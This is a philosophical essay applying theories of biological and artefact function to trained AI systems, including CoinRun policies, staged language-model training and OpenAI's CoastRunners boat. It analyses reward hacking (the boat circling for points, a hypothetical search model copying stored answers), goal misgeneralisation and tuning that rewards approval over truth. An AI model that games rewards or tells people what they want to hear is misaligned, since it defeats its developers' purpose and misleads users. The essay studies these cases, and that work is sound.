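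Suppose a state in the CoinRun policy makes the character run right. On Neander's approach, the state might represent only the open route it responds to, so it could be correct even when the coin is behind the character. On Millikan and Papineau's approach, it represents the coin as lying ahead, because running right succeeded in training only when that was true. Neander's approach explains what the network can detect, and Millikan and Papineau's explains why running right worked. Neither is obviously the only function that selection could create.

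### The selected effect and the present behaviour

A historical theorist who follows Millikan will say that the function of the policy's way of moving is to get coins, because training kept it for that effect. On this view, the policy fails when the character runs past a coin. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a similar backward-looking view based on Shea's work as promising.

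The policy is defective in that it fails at its function, but it isn't damaged. A diseased heart can't pump because the heart itself has changed, whereas the CoinRun policy has the same weights that got the coin during training. It is more like a healthy moth at a street lamp, because its surroundings have changed.

An account based on present dispositions gives a different answer. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say that a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there. They don't require the model to represent the goal internally or desire it. The policy's behaviour is consistent with both getting the coin and going right on the training levels, but only with going right on the test levels.

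Langosco and colleagues also applied the test that compares explaining behaviour as an agent's with explaining it as a device's. They constructed paths through a grid that went efficiently to where the target had been during training, though the target had since moved. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that these paths came from an agent. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the probability was about 0.07. A policy that reliably goes to the wrong place can therefore look just as goal-directed as one that goes to the right place.

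"Go right" is the better description for predicting what the policy will do on a new level. Someone who expected it to get the coin would be wrong about 40% of the time on Armstrong and colleagues' test levels, and would not expect the character to leave the coin behind and jump against the wall. But "go right" doesn't explain where the disposition came from. The policy goes right because doing so led to coins in training, and if the coin had always been somewhere else, training would presumably have produced a different disposition.

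Rewards are only part of that explanation, though, because a policy that looked for the coin would have earned just as much reward on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues suggest that going right was easier for the network to learn. So to explain why training produced one policy and not the other, we need to know the network's design and starting weights as well as its rewards.

The historical description does not by itself make better predictions about further training, because those predictions also depend on what the game will reward. If training continued on levels with the coin in random places and the coin was still rewarded, the policy would probably learn to get it. If the programmers rewarded reaching the right end instead, further training would strengthen the habit of running past the coin, even though the policy's past would be the same.

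The mouse experiments show that the disagreement can arise without a perfect match like the one between the coin and the right end. When the cheese was away from the corner on a small percentage of the levels, going to the corner sometimes earned nothing, while finding the cheese always earned a reward. Even Fodor could accept that the two differed in that history, yet the trained mouse still went to the corner.

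### A function of getting coins and a goal of going right

A natural reply is that the two accounts describe different things. The policy's way of moving has the function of getting coins because of its history, while the policy itself has the goal of going right because of its present organisation. Wright made a similar distinction between the function and the goal of the plankton's movement.

Going right also meets the combined standard drawn from the plankton example. The policy corrects its course to keep going right, and training kept these corrections because going right led to the coin. Getting the coin meets only the historical condition. On this view, the candidate goals are the effects that helped the policy earn rewards in training, and its present behaviour determines which of them is the goal.

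Other experiments show policies pursuing things that were useful in training only as a means to reward. In one of Langosco and colleagues' games, opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the policy earn more reward. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Shah and colleagues trained a policy to collect apples in a world with monsters, where shields offered protection but earned no reward. The training episodes were short, and monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, the policy kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after it had destroyed the monsters.

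Butlin's account doesn't fit this division of labour so well, because he uses a learner's history to identify its goals as well as its functions. As with the frozen hallway learner, his view treats running past the coin as a mistaken way of pursuing reward, not a successful way of pursuing something else. But the policy can't correct this supposed mistake on the test levels, because its weights no longer change.

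Shah and colleagues point out that the policy training produces can depend on the random starting weights. Suppose one training run produces a policy that goes right and another produces a policy that looks for the coin, and that both got the coin equally often at every stage of training. A historical theorist can say that the runs strengthened different responses, but both did so because the responses led to coins. Both policies therefore have the function of getting coins, and if their functions fixed their goals, they would have the same goal. Yet when the coin is behind the character, only the second policy turns back, and we can explain why only by looking at how the two policies work now.

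## Language models: several training stages, several histories

The CoinRun policy had the same reward throughout its training, but developers usually train a language model in stages, each with its own standard of success. The model first learns to predict text. Developers then tune it to give answers that people prefer, and many later reward it for completing multi-step tasks. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights. On a historical theory, one model could therefore have functions from more than one stage, and those functions could conflict.

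### Prediction on fixed text

Suppose that a model completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with either "Canberra" or "Sydney". As in the two-action learner, a single weight *w* sets the probability p of "Canberra". In the training text, 40% of such sentences end with "Canberra" and 60% with "Sydney", a common mistake. Each "Canberra" adds 1 − p to the weight and each "Sydney" subtracts p, so the average step is

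0.4(1 − p) − 0.6p = 0.4 − p

The weight settles where p is 0.4, which is a *w* of about −0.41.

Training has produced this tendency because it matches what people wrote. The training steps would be the same if the text were the same but the capital were somewhere else. But the capital affects the text, since some people wrote "Canberra" because they had learned it was the capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such indirect links are enough to connect a model's internal states with the world. People also know about ancient cities mostly through texts. Coelho Mollo and Millière also require that selection favoured the states because they carried information about the world.

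In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that prediction training can meet the second condition. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. A model trained on text in this language would probably predict it very well, so success at prediction doesn't require any connection with the world. Butlin took a similar view in 2021, though Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified it.

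The example shows that a model *can* learn to predict without tracking anything outside the text, but not that models trained on ordinary text learn that way. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tracking the world is sometimes the most efficient way to predict. For example, if a text expresses 1,000 facts in 100 ways each, a model could memorise 100,000 sentences, or it could store the facts and the 100 sentence forms separately. The second method takes much less room and works for combinations the text doesn't contain.

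The main evidence in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Simon Goldstein and B. A. Levinstein, comes from Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The researchers didn't give it the rules or show it a board. They then trained a second network, called a probe, to work out from Othello-GPT's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The paper reports that the probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. A probe might manage this by learning the rules itself, so researchers also altered Othello-GPT's activity directly to switch a square from one player to the other. Othello-GPT's predictions then changed to suit the altered board.

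This experiment shows how the network uses the activity now. It is reasonable to infer further that training kept the underlying weights because they tracked the board, since training favoured whatever improved the predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) the model's proximate function. They use "ultimate function" for a broader aim that the model achieves through prediction, and treat tracking the board as an example. In Othello-GPT the order seems reversed, because the network tracks the board in order to predict the move. The order matters little if selected effects include means as well as ends, as they did for the plankton.

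It is less clear that an Othello board counts as part of the world outside the text. A list of moves determines the position even if nobody sets out a board, and Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the rules of Othello work rather like a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others. Coelho Mollo and Millière make their claim about prediction tentatively and think it most plausible in areas with strict formal rules, but those are also the areas in which a model needs the least information about anything beyond the text.

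Other experiments concern real places and events. In one, researchers gave Llama-2 models the names of cities and landmarks and could read approximate locations from the models' internal activity. Iwan Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against concluding too quickly that the models represent geography. The match could be a coincidence, or the activity could match patterns in the training text, which match geography because people tend to mention nearby places together. On Shea's approach, the match with geography matters only if the model succeeds at a task because it exploits this match. If the match with the text explains all the success, the match with geography is a by-product, like the colour of the small balls in Sober's toy. Williams regards this as a question for further experiments.

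Even if prediction training gives a model functions that concern the world, those functions are not goals on Butlin's account. In 2022 he concluded that foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses, are not agents, because their outputs did not affect their inputs during training. If a model in training predicts "Sydney" where the writer put "Canberra", its next input still contains "Canberra". Likewise, AlexNet's answers never affected which picture came next. When people later use the model to write a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but this feedback did not shape its weights.

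### Tuning on preferences

A model that only predicts text may answer a question with more questions, since questions often come in lists. Developers therefore train it further. In instruction tuning, they use supervised learning on examples of good responses to make similar responses more likely. They then tune the model on human preferences. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes those that score well more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

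The penalty makes it possible to see how the two histories combine. Let *r* be the advantage in reward of "Canberra" over "Sydney", and β the strength of the penalty. With the usual form of penalty, the best compromise multiplies the odds of "Canberra" by e^(r/β). Since *w* is the logarithm of those odds,

w after tuning = w before tuning + r/β

If r is 1 and β is 0.5, the weight rises from −0.41 to 1.59, and the probability of "Canberra" rises from 40% to 83%. If 10% of the original text had said "Canberra", the same tuning would have raised the probability to 45%. The tuned model's tendency is therefore the sum of a part that reflects what people wrote and a part that reflects what people preferred.

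Coelho Mollo and Millière think this stage can give a model's internal states a function concerning the world. If people judge answers only by their accuracy, an answer's success depends on where the capital is, not on how often writers mention it. Training strengthens internal states that help the model give true answers, and those states acquire the function of carrying information about the facts. The model can still make mistakes, because a state can fail to perform its function.

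Grindrod objects that tuning is a relatively marginal procedure and that models are already impressive without it. Even without fine-tuning, GPT-3 improved on earlier fine-tuned models. He thinks it would be odd if such a minor step gave a model meaningful internal states. He holds instead that a model's words are meaningful because they belong to a language that already exists.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state's function does not depend on how impressive the system is. Some very simple organisms have internal states with functions, and a system without any could still produce impressive results. This is a good reply on a historical theory, where a state's function depends on which effects training selected for, not on how much training improved the model. More recently, they have also pointed out that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, which weakens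 Grindrod's premise.

A more difficult problem with the claim that people's preferences select for accuracy is that people can reward only the answers they believe to be accurate. Suppose the judges are right about 95% of the questions and reward whichever answer they believe. A model that always gives the true answer is rewarded 95% of the time, while one that always gives the answer the judges believe is rewarded every time. In CoinRun, getting the coin and going right earned the same reward throughout training, but here giving the approved answer earns more than giving the true one. Accuracy still helps to cause most of the rewards, so by Sober's definition there is selection for it, but it is selected as a means to approval. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly say that a model's training involves no direct pressure towards truth, only towards plausible or pleasant answers.

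The method of tuning also affects which of the model's own outputs have a history of success. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes the answers that are scored. Direct preference optimisation uses no reward model. It takes a fixed set of paired answers, which the model need not have written, and raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair while lowering that of the other. Millikan's basic definition requires earlier items to have actually had the effect, so reinforcement learning from human feedback supplies a better history than direct preference optimisation. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the two methods alike because both favour internal states that help produce better answers.

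They also discuss a variant of the Swampman case for models trained in several stages. One model goes through prediction training and tuning. Another goes through prediction training alone and, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights, so the two respond identically to everything. On their view, the second model has whatever functions prediction training can supply, but lacks those the first acquired through tuning.

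Suppose developers now tune the second model by having it write several answers to each question and comparing each answer's score with the average. If all the answers score the same, every difference is zero and the weights don't change. On Wright's formula, this tuning doesn't give the model the missing functions, because the model would have had the same dispositions without it. One could object that training would have corrected any worse answers, but that doesn't explain why the model has the dispositions it does.

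### Tasks with several steps

Developers can also reward a model for the result of a long series of steps. Suppose a model has to answer obscure questions and can use a search program. It writes a query, and the results become part of its next input. It can then write another query or give an answer. Once it answers, a program compares the answer with a stored one and gives a reward of 1 if they match. In a common form of this training, the model makes several attempts at each question. Training makes everything the model wrote in attempts that scored above the average more likely, and everything it wrote in attempts that scored below it less likely. It usually doesn't adjust the likelihood of the search results, because the model didn't write them.

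Suppose the model begins by searching in 20% of its attempts. It answers correctly 80% of the time after a search and 30% of the time from memory, so its average reward is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4

Attempts with a search score 0.4 above this average and attempts from memory score 0.1 below it. If a weight controls the choice as in the two-action learner, with a step size of 1, its average step is

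0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.08

in favour of searching. A query never earns a reward by itself. If the search program returned only blank pages, the model would be right 30% of the time either way and the average step would be zero. So training strengthens searching because of what it leads to, as with going left in the hallway.

By Butlin's criterion, a model trained this way seems to be an agent, at least when it searches. Its outputs affect its later inputs, and its reward depends on the whole episode. The learning process takes this into account by giving every step credit for the final result, much like Monte Carlo control, which Butlin accepts. Butlin did not draw this conclusion in 2022, and it is an inference from his criterion. His reason for excluding foundation models doesn't apply to this stage of training.

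The inference may extend to some preference tuning. When a model writes an answer and receives a score at the end, each token becomes part of the input for the next. If each token is an output, early tokens can raise the score by leading to better later ones, for example when the model sets out a calculation before giving the result. If the whole answer is a single output, the model is more like a bandit learner, whose choices don't affect what it faces next. Butlin's criterion doesn't specify how to divide outputs. The case with a search program is clearer because something outside the model responds between queries.

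Giving a language model tools isn't enough to give it new functions if its training doesn't depend on how the tools are used. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot. They think that connecting the model to the robot gave it no new functions, because the model was not trained further on whether the robot succeeded. Butlin would presumably say the same about goals. The model's outputs affect the world when people use it, but those effects did not shape its weights.

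The two accounts may differ about robots that learn from recorded movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that recent models trained on images, language and actions have internal states that training kept because they help the system act successfully. If training rewards only agreement with the recorded movements, Butlin's account would class such a model with the network that imitated DQN, as a system that could have functions related to movement without having goals of its own. The same would be true of a language model that learned to search only by copying another model's queries.

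The search model also behaves in the way the plankton standard requires. If its first query finds nothing useful, it can try different wording, and if one source is missing, it can look for another. If training strengthened these corrections because they led to rewarded answers, obtaining such an answer may be the model's goal. Goldstein and Levinstein would ask whether the model's behaviour is stable enough that pursuing a goal is the best explanation of it. In 2024 they found language models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

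The search model's reward depends on matching the stored answer, not on finding the truth. If the model finds the file of stored answers and copies from it, it gets the same reward as it would for careful research, in fewer steps. The CoinRun policy failed to produce the effect it was selected for when it ran past the coin, whereas the copying model produces exactly what was rewarded in training but defeats the purpose of that training. If matching the stored answer is the model's selected effect, a historical theorist can't call the copying a failure. If finding the truth was also selected, as a means of matching the answer, then the model has failed to find the truth but succeeded in matching the answer.

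A model can also adapt without any change to its weights. Given a prompt with a few examples of a task, it may infer the task and continue in the same way, which researchers call in-context learning. Some researchers have found that networks trained to predict sequences develop processes resembling gradient descent, which run while the network handles an input. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such processes can select patterns of activity for success at a task that concerns the world. This would give the model a very short selection history within a single conversation. Learning from a user's examples resembles supervised learning, but when the search model changes its query after a poor result, it is responding to an effect of its own output. Like Butlin's frozen policies, it can do this only if training has prepared it to, so the capacity to adapt comes from the earlier stages even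 if the particular adaptation doesn't.

### What happens to older functions

After tuning, the example model outputs "Canberra" 83% of the time, although only 40% of the original sentences contained it. The model has become worse at predicting those sentences, and its average loss on them has risen from about 0.67 to about 1.14. Is it now failing at something it is supposed to do?

Goldstein and Levinstein's account doesn't settle this as it stands. They treat the reduction of loss as the counterpart of natural selection, but the prediction loss favours a weight of −0.41, while tuning favours a higher one. The weights might have both functions, in which case tuning damaged the model as a predictor, or the latest loss alone might determine their function.

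Godfrey-Smith's theory supports something close to the second answer. He calls it a "modern history" theory because it counts only recent selection, as with the cave fish's eyes. On this view, the tendency to say "Canberra" now has the function of producing answers that people prefer. Predicting text explains how part of the tendency arose, but not why later training kept or strengthened it. So the higher loss is not a failure, just as a penguin's inability to fly is not.

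Many of the model's other abilities survive tuning but take on a new function. It learned grammar because grammar helps with prediction, and tuning preserves it because people prefer well-formed answers. Feathers may have a similar history, spreading first because they kept animals warm and later because they helped some of them fly. The search model's ability to write queries could have begun as an imitation of queries in its training text. Rewards then strengthened it because the queries led to correct answers. Grammar and query writing now serve newer ends, but predicting text doesn't, because the later rewards don't depend on matching what anyone wrote.

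Later training stages may leave other abilities unchanged. Suppose none of the tuning involves nursery rhymes and the model can still complete them. If a trait has a function only when recent selection has maintained it, this ability no longer has one. But in animals, a trait tends to decay through accumulated mutations once selection stops maintaining it, whereas a model's weights don't decay on their own. And if a function lapses whenever selection stops, a frozen model will eventually lose all its functions merely because time has passed.

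For trained models, a better version of the modern-history view would count the latest selection that affected each disposition, however long ago it happened. The rhymes would then keep their function from prediction training, the answer about Australia would get its function from tuning, and the search queries would get theirs from the last stage. The boundaries between these histories would be blurred, though, because the same weights contribute to many abilities, and changing them to improve one can accidentally alter another.

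The penalty used in tuning can also maintain tendencies that make no difference to the judges. Suppose the model tends to begin answers with "The" and the judges don't care how answers begin. If training happens to weaken this tendency, the penalty pushes it back towards its old strength. So a recent process maintains the tendency, but it does so because the tendency matches the earlier model. On the modern-history view, preserving the earlier model's style might then be a function in its own right. Developers do use the penalty partly to keep the model's writing fluent, which gives this reading some support, but the penalty would also preserve a bad habit that the judges didn't notice.

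These functions may not fit together. One stage might strengthen a tendency to agree with people while another strengthens a tendency to check facts, and a question that contains a false assumption could trigger both. Shea's requirement of unity of purpose is harder to meet after several stages than after one. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that many current systems combine one or more language models with memory, search programs and other tools. They ask whether the model, a planning component or the whole system has representations. A similar question arises about goals, because a system whose model was trained without its present tools may pursue an end that no part of its training selected.

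*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes an alternative in which the functions of AI systems don't depend on training history. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training consisted only of prediction. A component's function is whatever it contributes to answering them, even if the engineers know nothing about the component. Roman builders, for example, didn't know that certain minerals made their concrete durable in seawater, but the minerals still served that purpose. Supporters can add that researchers who look inside models usually want to know how the models perform their present tasks, not what an earlier stage rewarded.

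This avoids having to choose between the stages, but it has trouble with components that never work. On this account, a component malfunctions when it fails to make its characteristic contribution. A defective heart can inherit its function from hearts that worked, but if part of a new model has never contributed to anything, it is hard to say what its characteristic contribution would be. The deployment view does better with the search model that copies from the file of stored answers. The model's developers want it to answer questions nobody has answered yet, so on this view the copying is a failure, even though training would have rewarded it.

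## A thermostat, a sheepdog and a simulated boat: whose history it is

A new thermostat has the function of keeping a room at a steady temperature even before anyone connects it to a heater. It has no past successes, so its function must come from its makers, who built it for that purpose. Developers might give a language model a function in the same way, in which case the relevant history would be the developers' rather than the model's.

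### Functions that come from a maker

Millikan's basic definition of a proper function doesn't cover the first thermostat, because no earlier thermostat had controlled a temperature. Millikan covers it with derived proper functions. Roughly, an item has the derived proper function F if whatever produced it has the function of bringing about F and normally does so by producing items of this sort. The maker's intention produced the first thermostat, and on Millikan's view the proper function of an intention is to bring about what the person intends. An intention to control the temperature of rooms can do this by leading someone to build a thermostat, which then also has the function of controlling their temperature.

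Derived functions allow for malfunction. A maker who is tired or has poor materials may produce a thermostat that never works, but its function is still to control the temperature because it came from the same intention. If manufacturers keep copying a design because earlier thermostats of that design worked, controlling the temperature is also a direct proper function of the copies, as pumping is of hearts.

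A thermostat from a later batch meets the plankton example's standard for having a goal, since it corrects the temperature and manufacturers kept the design because it does so. The first thermostat behaved exactly the same way but, oddly, it meets the historical condition only if its maker's intention can substitute for selection.

### Artefacts that neither theory explains

*Artifacts and Organisms* (Longy, 2013) argues against explaining the functions of organs only by selection and those of artefacts only by intentions. Although selection can't explain the function of an artefact that is unique or the first of its type, intentions can't explain every other case. People may have improved the shape of hammer handles over thousands of years without anyone planning the result. In an example from the philosopher Beth Preston, people gradually turned pipe cleaners into a material for toys and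 crafts, a use their inventor never had in mind.

Even when an inventor intends a function, that intention may not determine what the function is. Longy imagines that the inventor of the cigarette holder meant it for manual workers with dirty hands. If smokers had still bought it to look sophisticated, making them look sophisticated would have been its function. She also imagines someone who builds a strange object from an old motorbike and declares that its function is to control the thoughts of people nearby, which nobody would accept. Millikan could say that such intentions don't normally succeed by producing such machines, but by that standard flying might not be the function of an early flying machine that never flew, even though flying does seem to be what it was for.

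Longy proposes that an artefact's function depends on a real probability of success. An item has the function of doing F only if it meets two conditions. It must belong to a kind whose members share causes, such as a common design, that give them a probability above 0 and below 1 of being able to do F. It must also exist because of this probability. A new invention can meet the second condition if its inventor discovered, before any such thing existed, that things of that type would do F. This resembles Koons's defence of Wright, which also relied on timeless facts about what things tend to do. Under Longy's proposal, the first thermostat has a function but the motorbike does not.

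Vermaas and Houkes (2013), in *Functions as Epistemic Highlighters*, start from the people who use artefacts. They had argued in 2003 that theories designed for biological functions don't work for technology. Their alternative relies on use plans, where a use plan is a series of actions that involves handling an artefact to reach a goal. For a thermostat, the plan might be to set the dial and leave it alone. Someone justifiably ascribes a function to the thermostat if she believes that it can control the temperature and that this helps the plan succeed, has evidence for both beliefs, and has passed the plan on to others or learned it from them. The theory suits tools well, but Vermaas and Houkes accept that extending it to biology has a drawback, because the heart's function would then depend on patterns that somebody picks out, and most people think hearts are for pumping whatever anyone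 thinks. Longy adds that the theory explains when people are justified in ascribing a function, which is different from explaining what a function is.

Engineering often combines planning with selection. Suppose engineers try several versions of a machine and find that those with a certain part vibrate less. They keep the part, and reducing vibration becomes its function, although nobody designed it for that. Longy also mentions evolutionary algorithms, in which a computer varies designs and keeps the better ones, and asks whether running one is more like testing or reasoning. Gradient descent raises a similar question, since engineers choose the procedure but not the individual weights.

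### What a breeder's intention adds

People who breed sheepdogs don't design the dogs' brains. They watch how the dogs behave around sheep and choose which ones will have puppies. Suppose that the dogs in one generation take an average of 10 minutes to gather a flock, and a breeder mates only some of the quicker ones, which average 8 minutes. Animal breeders predict the result with the equation

R = h²S

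Here *S* is the chosen parents' average minus their whole generation's average, or −2 minutes. The heritability h² is the fraction of this difference that parents pass on. If h² is 0.25, then *R* is −0.5 minutes, and the puppies should average 9.5 minutes when they grow up.

The breeder's reasons don't appear in the equation. The puppies would be just as quick if the breeder had wanted to win bets, or if nobody had meant to breed anything and farmers had fed the quicker dogs better, as long as the same dogs had the same numbers of puppies.

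Longy makes a similar point about an imagined plant that evolves a covering to keep out the pesticide DDT after people spray the area for years. The covering's function is to protect the plant from DDT, and this would still be its function if people had sprayed the DDT as an offering to a god. The sprayers didn't intend to change the plant, though, while the breeder intends to change the dogs. Longy thinks that some traits of industrial farm animals, which make farming easier but hinder the animals' survival, have functions more like those of artefacts.

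The breeder's intention can add a second standard. Suppose the breeder wants dogs that gather sheep gently but selects them only for speed. Some dogs are quick because they bite, and after several generations most of them do. Biting helps explain why these dogs exist, so gathering sheep quickly by biting is a selected effect. If the dogs also count as products of the breeder's intention, they have a derived function of gathering sheep gently. A dog that bites then does what its ancestors were selected for but fails to do what the breeder wanted.

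The disposition to gather sheep still belongs to the dog. A sheepdog in a family that has no sheep may try to round up the children, although neither its breeder nor its owner wants it to. The selection happened to its ancestors, but the dog inherited the disposition from them.

### A boat that doesn't finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case in which a trained system did something very different from what its trainers wanted. In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats round a course. Most people think the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would correlate with finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on racing games.

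The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It didn't finish the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Suppose, for illustration, that completing the course takes a minute and hits 30 targets, and that the three targets in the lagoon reappear every five seconds. A boat that circles there for a minute hits 36 targets, 20% more, and it can keep circling after the race would have ended.

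The CoinRun policy went wrong when testers moved the coin, but the boat did what earned rewards in the game it had trained on. Training strengthened the circling because circling hit targets. Training didn't keep the agent's steering for finishing the race, so finishing isn't a selected effect of that steering. The circling counts as a failure only by the standard of what people wanted. Those people belonged to two groups, since the game's makers decided what earned points and OpenAI's researchers decided to use the points as a reward.

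### The case for the designers

One answer is that the history belongs to the designers, because their choices explain what training produced. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which rewards steps on the way to the intended result. Such a reward can change which policy is best unless it has a form that researchers call potential-based. In the simplest version, programmers give each position *s* a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course. A move from *s* to s′ then earns

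Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With only this kind of reward, circling in the lagoon would have earned nothing overall, because a boat that returns to its starting point loses as much as it gains. The agent would presumably have learned something else. OpenAI suggests that imitating people, who nearly all try to finish, or getting a small amount of human feedback might also have steered the agent away from the lagoon.

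The designers also seem to supply the standard that the boat fails to meet. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) opens with the boat and defines reward hacking by comparing a proxy reward with a true objective. Here the proxy is the score, and the true objective is finishing the race, which is what the researchers wanted. Without a purpose like theirs, the score would not be a proxy for anything.

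Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, offers a deeper reason for attributing the history to the designers. Aristotle held that a natural thing contains a source of its own characteristic changes, as an acorn does when it grows into an oak, while an artefact does not. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and it becomes a bed again only if someone rebuilds it. Fourie treats advanced AI systems as artefacts in this sense. They may have complicated feedback loops and even modify themselves, but people impose the systems' ends from outside through design, training and deployment.

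In the boat's case, however, design and training favoured different ends. Fourie allows that people can impose conflicting ends on a system, and that some of its behaviour may arise by accident, when unrelated causes meet. The agent may well have first entered the lagoon by accident, but it did not learn to stay there by accident, because training strengthened circling when it earned points. If everything that training strengthens counts as imposed, then so does the circling, and calling an end "imposed" no longer shows that it was the designers' end.

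Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a conclusion similar to Fourie's about language models, but starts from biology. A living thing must keep renewing its own parts, and natural selection has given it drives that help it do so. A language model doesn't maintain itself. If the electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore the power. Heylighen calls these models "allotelic", from the Greek for "other" and "end", because any goals they form serve the goals that users give them. They have only "acquired preferences", and the pressure on them has been to be useful, not to survive.

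The sheepdog makes this argument less convincing, because breeders also selected it for usefulness. Heylighen could answer that the dog has its own drives, such as hunger, but a well-fed sheepdog still gathers sheep, which does nothing to keep it alive. A disposition can apparently belong to an animal without helping it maintain itself. One could still hold that only something with survival drives can have ends of its own, but this needs a separate argument. The boat also doesn't fit the idea of serving a user's goal, since it had no prompt to follow and its circling gave OpenAI nothing it wanted.

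The main problem with attributing the selection history to the designers is that their purpose had very little effect on it. If the researchers had secretly hoped for a boat that went in circles, but had used the same game, reward and algorithm, training would have gone the same way. Their choice of reward matters to the explanation, as the breeder's choice of dogs does. But once that choice is fixed, their hopes make no further difference to what the agent learns.

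### Dennett's robot

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, argues against the view that a machine's purposes are second-hand in a way that human purposes are not. He describes a device in an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Someone moves it to Panama and uses it to accept quarter-balboas, which American mints made from the same metal stock. Nothing inside the device has changed, but accepting a US quarter is now a mistake. Dennett expects his opponents, who include Fodor and the philosopher John Searle, to agree, because they hold that an artefact's states mean something only because of what people use it for, while human thoughts have a meaning of their own.

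Dennett then imagines someone who wants to experience the 25th century, so she sleeps in a refrigerated capsule until 2401, inside a robot she has built to protect her. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with rival robots, so it makes its own plans, some of which may be bad for her. Dennett argues that if the robot's purposes are still only derived from hers, then human purposes are derived too. He relies on Richard Dawkins's view that organisms are survival machines for their genes, in which case people would serve their genes as the robot serves the sleeper.

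One objection is that genes don't want anything, so they have no purposes from which ours could derive. Dennett accepts that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. He replies that it still favours designs for particular reasons, as it favoured hearts because they pump, not because they beat rhythmically, and that these reasons are enough to set a standard. But his opponents can use selection's lack of foresight to argue that no one had a purpose before we did, so ours are not derived in the way the robot's are.

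*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) makes a related objection to a later version of the argument, which is that it doesn't show that the contents of human thoughts are derived. Intentionality is the capacity of thoughts to be about things. The paper finds in Dennett's article, among other conclusions, that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction between derived and original intentionality. These are hard to combine, because calling something derived makes little sense without something to contrast it with.

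Dennett could drop the word "derived" and keep the comparison. His argument would then be that a purpose is no less real for coming from a designer. This answers the objection that the boat can't have purposes because people built it. It doesn't establish what the boat's purposes are, and Dennett thinks that when the evidence supports several interpretations equally well, there may be no further fact about which one is right.

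### The case for the model

Dennett reports that Dretske gave a different answer about the robot. Dretske thought that an artefact could acquire original purposes by learning, but couldn't have them when it was first built. On this view, the robot's first movements express only its maker's plans. After it has learned from what happens to it, some of its states have functions of their own.

The boat's steering fits this description well, since the agent's dispositions changed because of what its own actions led to. If early in training the targets in the lagoon had stopped reappearing, circling would have stopped earning points and the agent would probably have learned to do something else, even if everyone at OpenAI had wanted it to keep circling.

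An experimenter decides which lever gives a rat food, but the habit of pressing that lever is still the rat's. This is one answer to the objection that researchers set the agent's reward. A critic can reply that the rat liked food before the experiment began, while the agent had no tendency to seek points until a program started changing its weights. That difference is real, but the rat didn't choose to like food either. Natural selection gave it that liking, so the reply works only if an evolved standard can be an animal's own while a standard that people supply can't be a machine's. Dennett's comparison is meant to undermine that assumption.

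Fodor's objection to Dretske is about when learning ends. If a state's meaning is still developing during learning, the learner can't yet make a mistake about it, so Fodor asks whether anything marks the end of learning. When engineers stop training a network, there is a definite last step, which answers the question in a way. But it would be strange if a turn of the boat could be a mistake after that step, while the same turn just before it could not. It would be better to say that standards develop gradually as training strengthens a disposition, though this leaves borderline cases.

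Attributing the selection history to the model alone creates another problem. If the agent's only standard comes from what training reinforced, then it did very well by that standard and nothing about it went wrong. People who call the case a failure would have to mean that the training or the researchers failed.

### A designed process and a selected product

The remaining answer is that there are two histories, one for the training process and one for the steering. The researchers designed the training process to produce agents that are good at racing games. Training produced the steering and kept it because it hit targets. The process failed at its designed function by producing steering that succeeded at hitting targets.

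Something similar happens when animals learn. Natural selection shaped the capacity to learn, and each animal's experience then shapes its habits. Heylighen describes taste as a stand-in for natural selection, because an animal that spits out bitter berries avoids being poisoned without any of its kind having to die. Such stand-ins can mislead. If a bird keeps returning to a bush for sweet berries that slowly make it ill, its capacity to learn has failed to do what it evolved for, but the habit still gets the bird what it learned the habit to get. Similarly, a game's score is a stand-in for racing well. Heylighen calls reinforcement learning a form of this indirect selection, although he denies that it gives language models inherent values.

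This answer lets OpenAI's researchers call the reward faulty without implying that the agent has broken down. It also explains why the designers and the training both seem relevant, since each helps explain something different. But the histories aren't entirely separate. If the function of the training process is to produce agents that finish races, Millikan's definition may give the steering a derived function of finishing them. The steering would then have two conflicting functions, like those of the dogs that bite.

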